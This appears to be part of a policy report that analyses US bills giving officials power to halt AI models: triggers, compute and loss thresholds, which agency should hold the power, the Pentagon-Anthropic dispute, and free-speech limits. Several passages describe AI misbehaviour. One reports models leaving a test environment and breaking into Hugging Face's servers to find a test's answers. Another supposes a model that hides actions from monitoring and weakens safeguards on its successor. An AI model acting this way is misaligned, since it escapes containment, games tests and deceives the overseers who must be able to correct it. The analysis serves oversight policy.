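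Congress might prefer to use a single score for general ability as the trigger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on one such index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. A score that only the leading models reach today could therefore soon describe many ordinary ones. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure such growth properly, because he argues that no measure of AI has equal units like degrees Celsius.

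His objection is much more damaging to limits on capability growth, like those the SAFE AI Act draft would allow, than to a pass mark. A pass mark only requires that more capable models score higher. Officials can't enforce a growth limit fairly unless a ten-point gain represents the same increase in capability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

Harm that has already happened is the easiest trigger to prove but the least useful for preventing a catastrophe. An official's prediction can trigger the power before harm occurs and cover dangers that nobody listed, but it may be wrong.

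### The break-in that began as a test

The 13 July draft of the Kill Switch Act excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so whether it covers the Hugging Face break-in depends partly on how a judge reads that exclusion.

The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI's models had left their controlled environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers, so that part of the episode was not red-teaming. The government would have a harder time showing that it wasn't "other structured testing", because the draft doesn't define that term, which might well cover testing outside a controlled environment. OpenAI's evaluation was also still running when the models broke into the servers to find its answers.

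The government would have the better argument about the exclusion's purpose. The exclusion protects companies that provoke bad behaviour to study it, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a study. A judge would probably accept that what happened on its servers was outside the test. But an emergency law should not depend on how a judge is likely to read it, and Congress could easily add that the exclusion ends once a model reaches systems whose owners have not consented.

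The next obstacle is that OpenAI never released the research prototype that caused most of the damage. The draft covers a company that offers "such technology" to others and earns enough from it. OpenAI presumably qualifies through its commercial models, and the draft then requires it to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". The text supports two readings of that phrase. Homeland Security could argue that it includes any sufficiently expensive model OpenAI has, sold or not. OpenAI could answer that it includes only a system the company offers to others, which the prototype was not.

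The Secretary of Homeland Security would still need to find that a covered incident had occurred. Unless the damage reached $100 million, that finding would probably have to rest on concealment or the pursuit of an unintended goal. OpenAI wanted its models to solve the test, so it could argue that they pursued the intended goal by an unintended method. However, the draft's examples, which include altering safety restrictions without permission, suggest otherwise.

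The July FRONTIER Act has fewer gaps here. Its emergency power covers internal use and has no exception for tests. The model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", but a judge would be unlikely to read those words as excluding every unreleased model, because the bill mentions internal use so often. If the prototype took more than 10^26 operations, the remaining issue would be the size of the danger. A break-in to 41 servers falls far short of $1 billion in damage, so the Commerce Secretary would have to show that the model could foreseeably cause that much in a single incident, perhaps by tampering with software that thousands of other companies download. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, which would help OpenAI's case but not settle it.

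The containment language that Subramanyam wanted to add could avoid most of these arguments by making developers isolate models during tests.

### A leading model below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed to a clarification that the figure already includes the later stages of training, so counting those stages would not put the models above the threshold. A commenter replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most"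 models.

S. 5616, S. 2938 and the July FRONTIER Act would not cover a model like this, however dangerous it was. The Kill Switch Act might not cover it either, since 7 × 10^25 operations would cost about $97 million at $2 per chip-hour. Of the bills in the table, only S. 5493 has a compute threshold low enough to cover it.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security conflicting instructions about the threshold for which models are covered. The Under Secretary must set it so that it includes the models that present catastrophic risk, and must account for better algorithms, which would normally mean lowering it. But the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise it.

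The gap can exempt whole companies, because the July bill applies only to a developer that has at least started to train a model above the threshold. A company that spent $10 billion on AI but stopped training every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill.

A smaller model would also lose the bill's protections, because the clause that makes section 8 the only lawful route to a halt applies only to frontier models. Officials could still use an export-control letter against it, like the one Anthropic received in June.

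Lowering the threshold helps for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After *t* years, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take

10^26 / 3^*t*

operations, which is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore start to miss such models soon after that. It would also cover many more harmless models in the meantime.

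Computing power is still worth monitoring. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes all the experiments that come before a final training run. Measuring the total computing power a company uses could therefore be more informative than measuring the amount used for each model.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

A developer might use a model for much of its AI research, without giving customers access, and discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the staff's monitoring tools. S. 5616 and S. 2938 could not stop the developer from using the model this way, because they restrict only deployment.

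Concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident under the draft Kill Switch Act, and the exclusion for testing does not apply because the model was doing ordinary work. The Secretary would again have difficulty determining whether a model that nobody can buy is a covered technology of the company.

The July FRONTIER Act clearly covers the model if it is large enough, but its trigger fits this case poorly because the Secretary would have to connect the hidden work to a single incident large enough to count as catastrophic. A model that quietly weakened the safeguards on its successor might contribute to such an incident a year later. The Secretary would have to show, possibly before the successor exists, that this was foreseeable and that the first model's contribution would be material.

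The evidence would also be inside the company. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. A company might be less forthcoming if it expected a shutdown order to follow.

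Regular measurements could at least help an agency decide where to look. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A jump like that would justify sending inspectors but not an automatic halt, because a model can do a lot of research under close supervision without harming anyone.

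It is also not always clear when sharing a model outside the company counts as deployment. Under the July FRONTIER text, giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. The exception sensibly covers independent testing, but a developer might describe a preview for 20 business customers as an evaluation and postpone its transparency report.

### A model that anyone has already downloaded

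Once a model's weights are public, the main legal question is whether a bill applies to people who download and modify them.

The two Senate testing bills cover some people who modify existing models. S. 5616 counts anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer, and S. 2938 counts anyone who "substantially modifies" one for use in commerce. Either bill could keep such a person from releasing the modified version without meeting the bill's conditions, but not from running it privately.

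The July FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether someone who downloads a frontier model and trains it further becomes a frontier developer. A downloader who gives a few hours of extra training to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has arguably produced another frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. But a frontier developer must have trained a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the downloader personally used almost none. On one reading, a student with a single chip becomes a frontier developer who must report safety incidents to the government. On the other, the Secretary has no authority over the student unless the student is acting in concert with the original developer. A judge would probably prefer the second reading, since Congress could hardly have meant to regulate every student who adapts a model.

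An agency could do more about companies that host open-weight models for paying customers. Lieu has said that his Kill Switch Act would not affect open-weight models, but the 13 July draft covers whoever operates a system and sells access to it, and a big cloud company might earn enough to be covered. When CISA updates the definitions, it must also consider how developers make model weights available, so it could write a rule for large hosts. Suspending these hosts would stop many casual users but have little effect on a criminal group with its own chips.

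S. 5493 is the only bill in the table that covers private copies, because it bans possession. To enforce the ban, American police would have to find those copies, and they would need another government's help to search computers abroad.

Since nobody can recall published weights, the only trigger that works well for them is a capability test or a prediction before publication.

### False alarms and misses

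Any trigger will halt some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials decide whether to halt each of 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous. A broad trigger might halt 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, while a narrow trigger might halt 50% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones.

| Illustrative result | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
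|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models halted | 18 | 10 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 10 |
| Safe models halted | 98 | About 10 |

Because dangerous models are rare, 98 of the 116 halts under the broad trigger are mistakes, even though the officials are right about 90% of the models they look at. Compared with the narrow trigger, the broad one stops eight more dangerous models and 88 more safe ones, or 11 extra safe models for each extra dangerous one. The broad trigger is the better choice if missing a dangerous model does more than 11 times as much harm as halting a safe one.

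The same reasoning applies to a single decision. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, and *H* the cost of halting it if it is safe. A halt is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

If *M* is 99 times *H*, officials should halt the model whenever the probability of a catastrophe is above 1%. The July FRONTIER Act could allow this, because it requires the Secretary to find a "material" risk, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe may well be material. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could act only after an incident had happened.

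Under the formula, the right trigger also varies from case to case. A short or narrow order makes *H* smaller, so it needs less evidence than one that shuts down a whole product for months. If criminals can get the same help from a model they have already downloaded, halting a hosted one prevents little, so *M* is small. *M* is largest when a developer is about to publish dangerous weights, because the agency will have no later chance to act.

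Wrongly covering a safe model usually does much less harm than wrongly halting one, since a reporting rule only requires some paperwork from the developer. Congress can therefore set a low coverage threshold without much harm in a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which requires a separate finding before anyone has to stop. A low threshold would do much more harm in S. 5493, where crossing it is enough to stop the work.

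### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

Some researchers would measure how well a model has learned instead of how much work went into it. During its first stage of training, called pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of

−log2(*q*)

where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 3, and a better model would have a lower one. Researchers often express the same result as perplexity, which is 8 in this example.

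In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's figures, partly because he wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

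A loss limit would cover an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold missed. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could stop pretraining at the limit and still make the model much more capable. Kaplan, who values loss as a research tool, wrote that a complete system of limits would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

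*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting what a company does with its chips. The company would log every job, with details such as the chip-hours, user, model and type of work. It would then publish the share of its computing power that went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a limit lowers that share from 66% to 20%, which cuts the computing power for such work by about 70% if the total stays the same. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that basic logging would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

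Someone would have to decide which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exclude some safety work and product development so that companies can spend their remaining computing power on it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. That preference is reasonable when wrongly counting harmless work only uses up part of a company's allowance, but it does more harm when the mistake shuts down a product.

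A limit on research could replace the pause in S. 5493 more easily than it could replace an emergency order. The limit would slow a whole company without identifying any dangerous model, and a developer that had already finished a dangerous model could keep selling it without exceeding the limit.

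## Who should hold the power

Most of the triggers in these bills depend on one official's judgement, so it matters what that official knows and who can fire them. S. 5616, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and both versions of the FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Commerce Department. The Kill Switch Act would give it to Homeland Security, S. 2938 to the Energy Department, and S. 5493 to a new cabinet department. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework called for an independent body, but a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 has made such a body much harder to create.

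### What each agency would bring

Commerce has the most relevant experience. Its testing unit, CAISI, already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement, and its export-control bureau restricts technology exports. In April 2024, Senator Romney's group cited the department's standards and export-control staff when it listed Commerce as one option for running its licensing scheme.

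But CAISI is small. In 2024 Congress gave its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have provided $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year for the whole centre, roughly the computing cost at which the Kill Switch Act starts to cover a single model.

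Commerce also has a conflict of interest. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the text of that June draft, lists American leadership in AI and faster adoption among the centre's purposes, ahead of measuring risks to national security. The department also promotes exports, and since 2025 has run a programme to sell packages of American AI abroad. A Secretary who suspended a leading model would be cutting sales that colleagues were trying to increase. That didn't stop Lutnick in June, but it would give a reluctant Secretary another reason to wait.

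The Energy Department has far more scientists than CAISI. It oversees 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons or run the country's largest supercomputers, so it could do classified weapons tests that CAISI would need help with. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Hawley and Blumenthal on why they wanted testing, but not on why Energy should do it. Blumenthal also wanted the programme to look for threats to labour markets and civil liberties, which weapons laboratories know very little about.

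Giving the Energy Department this power could create a conflict of interest, because the department wants AI companies' help with its own research. Leading developers are partners in its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split up the commission in the mid-1970s, partly because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. The promotional half later became part of the Energy Department.

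Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps companies and other agencies respond to hacks, which suits a bill that applies only after an incident. CISA has a budget of about $3 billion a year, but it lost roughly a third of its about 3,400 staff in 2025. Its staff mostly defend networks and have little experience testing frontier models or giving companies orders. They also have reason to fear displeasing a president. In November 2020 Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, who had publicly contradicted his claims of election fraud.

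The department that Sanders and Casar propose would not have to promote exports or please research partners, but it would start with no staff. Homeland Security opened within a few months of its 2002 founding law because Congress built it from 22 existing agencies. The government has no comparable supply of AI experts to transfer, so the new department would have to hire them from the companies it regulated or compete with those companies' salaries.

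The president could fire the head of any of these departments for refusing to halt a model, or for halting the wrong one.

### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from removing members of some commissions without a cause such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, and held that Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC member, without cause.

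According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it. Ordering a developer to stop training a model would clearly be an exercise of that power. Congress could still create an AI commission, but it probably could not prevent the president from firing the commissioners without cause.

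The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition to rely on. The ABA Journal reported that Justices Thomas and Barrett thought the majority was wrong on the substance, and that Justices Alito and Gorsuch thought it had taken up the case too early.

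Chief Justice Roberts left room for independent agencies that "assist" Congress with its own functions, in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Congress could therefore assign model testing to a body like the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and let a department issue any orders to halt training or deployment. The testers could publish an unwelcome result without fearing for their jobs, though an official the president could fire would still decide how to respond.

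A commission also cannot act until several members agree. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote, but warns that such rules may slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

Requiring votes from both parties to halt a model would protect developers from politically motivated halts, but it would also let a president disable the commission by firing members. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to halt a model. The president could not halt a critic's model without persuading at least one member of the other party. But he could fire both of that party's members, and the remaining three could not reach four votes. The National Labor Relations Board was similarly disabled when it lacked a quorum for most of 2025, after Trump fired one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox.

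*Slaughter* didn't settle whether the president can directly remove lower officials appointed by a department head. Under the June draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, so Congress might still be able to protect the director from removal, though it could not protect the Secretary who signs the order.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department used a national security power against Anthropic, an American AI company that had publicly disagreed with it. The department did not try to stop Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public, but the case is the best available evidence of how an administration might treat a critic if it had the power to halt training or deployment.

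The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree, and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused.

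At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "Radical Left AI company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the formal decision on 3 March under two different statutes, so two courts heard the dispute.

Other agencies quickly followed the president's post. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders, Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools, and the Securities and Exchange Commission removed Claude from its systems. Congress had designed the nuclear and securities commissions to be independent, and they complied four months before *Slaughter*. This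 suggests that moving the halting power to another agency would provide little protection from a determined president. It doesn't prove that any of these agencies would invent a safety finding, because obeying an instruction about which software to use is routine.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that officials had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair process, and misapplied a law about sabotage by "an adversary". Emil Michael, the defence official who is now building the SI Force's reporting system, wrote the four-page memo that contained the government's whole rationale. It was dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The morning after the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close here" on a contract, which seems inconsistent with suspecting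 the company of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The department had tolerated that advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025, he wrote, and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term (quoted in *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, Reason, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

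The 2018 law covers sabotage and other ways to "manipulate" a system. The majority decided that manipulation requires no bad motive, so the law can cover a supplier that openly limits how customers may use its product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling could turn the law into a way to coerce suppliers. The majority also gave the department extra deference because the case involved national security, and the government would surely ask for the same in a case about halting a model.

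Both courts may be partly right about the motive. The contract plainly started the quarrel, and the military has a fair complaint about a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. But if the department had only wanted a different supplier, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Forbidding contractors to buy from Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military looks much more like punishment.

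Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

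The courts were also slow. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court expedited the case but still ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition. By then, a provisional order and a first final order under the July FRONTIER Act would both have expired.

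### Safeguards that bind and safeguards that record

An administration that wanted to punish a developer for criticising the president could leave the developer's application unanswered under the MONITOR Act, allege an imminent catastrophic risk under the July FRONTIER Act, or cite a trivial incident under the Kill Switch Act draft. The bills include several safeguards that might prevent this, but only some bind the official who holds the power.

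| Safeguard | Where it appears | Does it bind the official? |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | July FRONTIER Act, for final orders | Yes, once a court can review the order |
| Written explanation | S. 5616, for a prohibition on deployment | Only indirectly, by giving a court reasons to examine |
| Technical assessment | July FRONTIER Act, for final orders | Only if the Secretary has chosen to publish methods |
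| Consultation | Kill Switch Act draft, with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | No, because neither can veto the order |
| Report to Congress | July FRONTIER Act, within three days; Kill Switch Act draft, with no deadline | No |
| Expiry date | July FRONTIER Act, after 45 days and then every 90 | Yes, although the Secretary can renew a final order |

The law that Judge Lin applied already had several of these safeguards. Before labelling a company a supply-chain risk, Hegseth had to consult other officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees. Neither the department's files nor the letters to Congress contain any discussion of less intrusive measures, and Hegseth had announced the decision before any of the paperwork existed. The department later conceded procedural errors,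 which helped Judge Lin set the designation aside, but only after almost six months.

A written finding restrains an official only if an order issued without one is void and a judge can rule on the order soon. Otherwise, a Secretary can decide first and have somebody write the reasons afterwards. Reports to Congress are a weaker restraint. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an official's decision by its own vote alone, so it would have to pass a new law to overturn an order, and the president could veto that law. The reports would help committees ask difficult questions, and a Secretary who expects a public hearing may be more careful.

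Expiry dates work better because an order ends even if the government does nothing. But a company could still lose its customers during a first, short order.

A technical assessment could be the most useful protection against a false finding, because faking test results that other experts can check is harder than writing a memo about trust. Congress could require a national laboratory to conduct one for every final order. Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories, so the president could not fire the scientists directly, though the department could pressure the contractor.

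Federal judges have the job security that commissioners have just lost. Congress could let an official halt a model immediately but make the order lapse unless a judge approved it within a week. Emergency wiretaps in foreign intelligence cases already work roughly like this.

### An official who never acts

All of these safeguards apply only when an official issues an order. Doing nothing requires no written finding or report, which makes inaction slightly more attractive.

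An official who is close to the industry may need little encouragement to be lenient. The Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore oil companies and regulated their safety, and government investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from those companies. The Interior Department broke the agency up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June had signed an order earlier that month that Broadband Breakfast described as a retreat from stricter oversight of the industry. An administration can be lenient towards the industry in general and harsh towards one company, so both remain risks.

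Courts rarely intervene when an agency fails to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can overcome that presumption by telling the agency when it must act, but the emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act draft are optional.

Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to answer each verifier's referral under the FRONTIER Act within a few days, with written reasons for any refusal and a copy to the relevant committees. The Secretary could still refuse, but few officials would want to sign a refusal that investigators might read after a disaster. To bind the Secretary, Congress would have to make an order compulsory once the evidence reached a certain level, and the Secretary could then no longer try a narrower fix first.

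Giving the power to two officials could reduce either the risk of ignoring a real danger or the risk of a political halt, but would increase the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each official would independently ignore a real danger 30% of the time and agree to a political halt 10% of the time.

| Who can issue an order | Real danger ignored | Political halt goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 30% | 10% |
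| Either of two officials | 9% | 19% |
| Both officials together | 51% | 1% |

A sensible compromise would let either official order a one-week halt but require both to extend it. Halts ordered for political reasons would then usually be short, and a real danwould usually lead to a halt of at least a week. But the figures in the table hold only if the two officials decide independently. If the same president can fire both, they will tend to sign together or wait together, and requiring the second signature will make much less difference than the table shows. Requiring a judge's signature as the second one would make more difference.

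## Civil-liberties objections: speech, due process and secrecy

A judge reviewing an order to halt a model would soon face arguments based on the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fifth, which forbids the government to take property without due process of law. Civil-liberties groups have made both arguments about AI, but more often about the export controls of June 2026 than about any bill.

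### Where the groups stand

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that those export controls deprived the public of tools that free expression depends on. But it accepted that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited regulation if the rules were rational and evenhanded.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found no major new threat to speech in the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, but wanted Congress to limit export controls and similar powers because "a decision by one government official can silence entire models". That finding doesn't extend to the July bill, which added emergency orders. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by Cato in July, Londoño (2026) rejected FDA-style approval but thought the administration's unwritten system might be worse, because the FDA at least has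 to decide on technical grounds, within limits set by Congress.

The free-speech group FIRE prefers existing laws against fraud and defamation to rules imposed on developers in advance. It was criticising proposals like TRAIGA, a Texas AI bill, rather than either federal emergency bill.

Some advocacy groups support a power to halt models. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the July FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft for displacing too much state law. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, proposes in *Check Before Launch* (2026) to keep any model that fails a mandatory review off the market. Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* attacked the June draft over state law, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal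 Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) was also about state law. Neither group gives a position on halting power in its statement.

### Is a model speech?

The full First Amendment argument against a halt would run like this:

1. Publishing a model's weights, or offering the model to the public, is protected expression.
2. A licence requirement or a suspension forbids that expression in advance, which makes it a prior restraint.
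3. No exception to the rule against prior restraints applies.
4. So the licence requirement or suspension is unconstitutional.

The claim about weights usually rests on *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a case EFF supported. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had written an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence before posting it online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2–1. It held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is a way for programmers to exchange ideas. It left open whether the same is true of object code, the version that a machine runs. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

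Mark and Scher, who favour regulation, compare weights to object code in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers discuss with each other, but not weights, because nobody discusses trillions of them one by one. The comparison is reasonable, but this argument may exclude too much. Nobody reads the numbers in a music file either, yet a ban on publishing one would plainly raise a free-speech question because of what people hear when they play it. So whether weights are protected probably depends on whether the model's output is protected.

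Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that it is. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", but she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

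TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, replied in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that the judge's approach would let the government dictate what models may and must say. This is a good reply, because a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would be censorship whether or not a chatbot can be a speaker. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* questions whether the Constitution protects chatbot output, citing chatbots that have drawn children into romances or helped them attempt suicide. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which people keep their right to speak when they write with a model, but the model has no rights of its own.

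A court would probably assume that the First Amendment protects a public chatbot to some degree. It would have less reason to assume this about a model used only inside the company. A developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the creation of information as speech. But a prototype running commands on a company's servers has no readers, and its work would count as expression only under a very broad definition of the term.

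### Does the order target what a model does?

If offering a model is speech, a licence requirement is almost by definition a prior restraint. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) suggests that an emergency order suspending a model after release would be one too. In that case, a Minnesota court had shut down a newspaper over its past issues, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because it also forbade future ones. Suspending a model would likewise block its future answers.

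The government's best reply is that it is halting a dangerous function, regardless of the content of the model's output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution, which was unrelated to the books it sold. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to software in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did when run.

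This reply works for only some of the dangers the July FRONTIER Act covers. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers or evades its developer's control is engaging in conduct, and a judge could treat the order much like the closure in *Arcara*. But a model that helps a customer make a nerve agent does so by explaining how. In a comparable case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the law against giving terrorist groups material support regulates speech because of its content when the support consists of advice, and that judges must then examine it more strictly. The government still won. It might also win a case about weapons advice, but it couldn't rely on calling the advice conduct and would need evidence of the danger.

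The breadth of an order also matters. The bookseller in *Arcara* could sell the same books at another address, but a developer could not offer a suspended model anywhere. Under the July bill, the suspension would normally also cover modified versions. The government's reply would support an order disconnecting a model from hacking tools much better than one that also stopped the model from answering questions about history.

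### Exceptions and the *Freedman* safeguards

The rule against prior restraints has a narrow exception for grave danger. The Court in *Near* gave the example of publishing the sailing dates of troopships. The government failed to meet this standard in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), though, a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court reviewed the order.

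Mark and Scher summarise the exception as requiring a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Instructions for making a pathogen could meet that test. The July FRONTIER Act sets a lower standard, because its definition of "imminent" could cover harm that is years away. A narrower definition would make the bill easier to defend in court and fairer to developers.

Congress could also rely on the rules for licensing schemes. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and a Baltimore exhibitor named Ronald Freedman showed one without asking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for him but did not forbid film licensing altogether. It required these safeguards:

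- the censor must grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period;
- any ban before a judge rules must be as brief as possible;
- the court must decide promptly;
- the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

Later cases clarified how much delay is allowed. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court struck down a Chicago ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before a case reached a judge. In 1971 it interpreted a customs law on obscene imports to give the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. A provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act could keep a developer out of court for 45 days on most claims, and the developer would then have to bring the case itself. If *Freedman* applies, that is probably too slow. The 13 July draft of the Kill Switch Act would let a company sue at once, but the company would still have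 to start the case.

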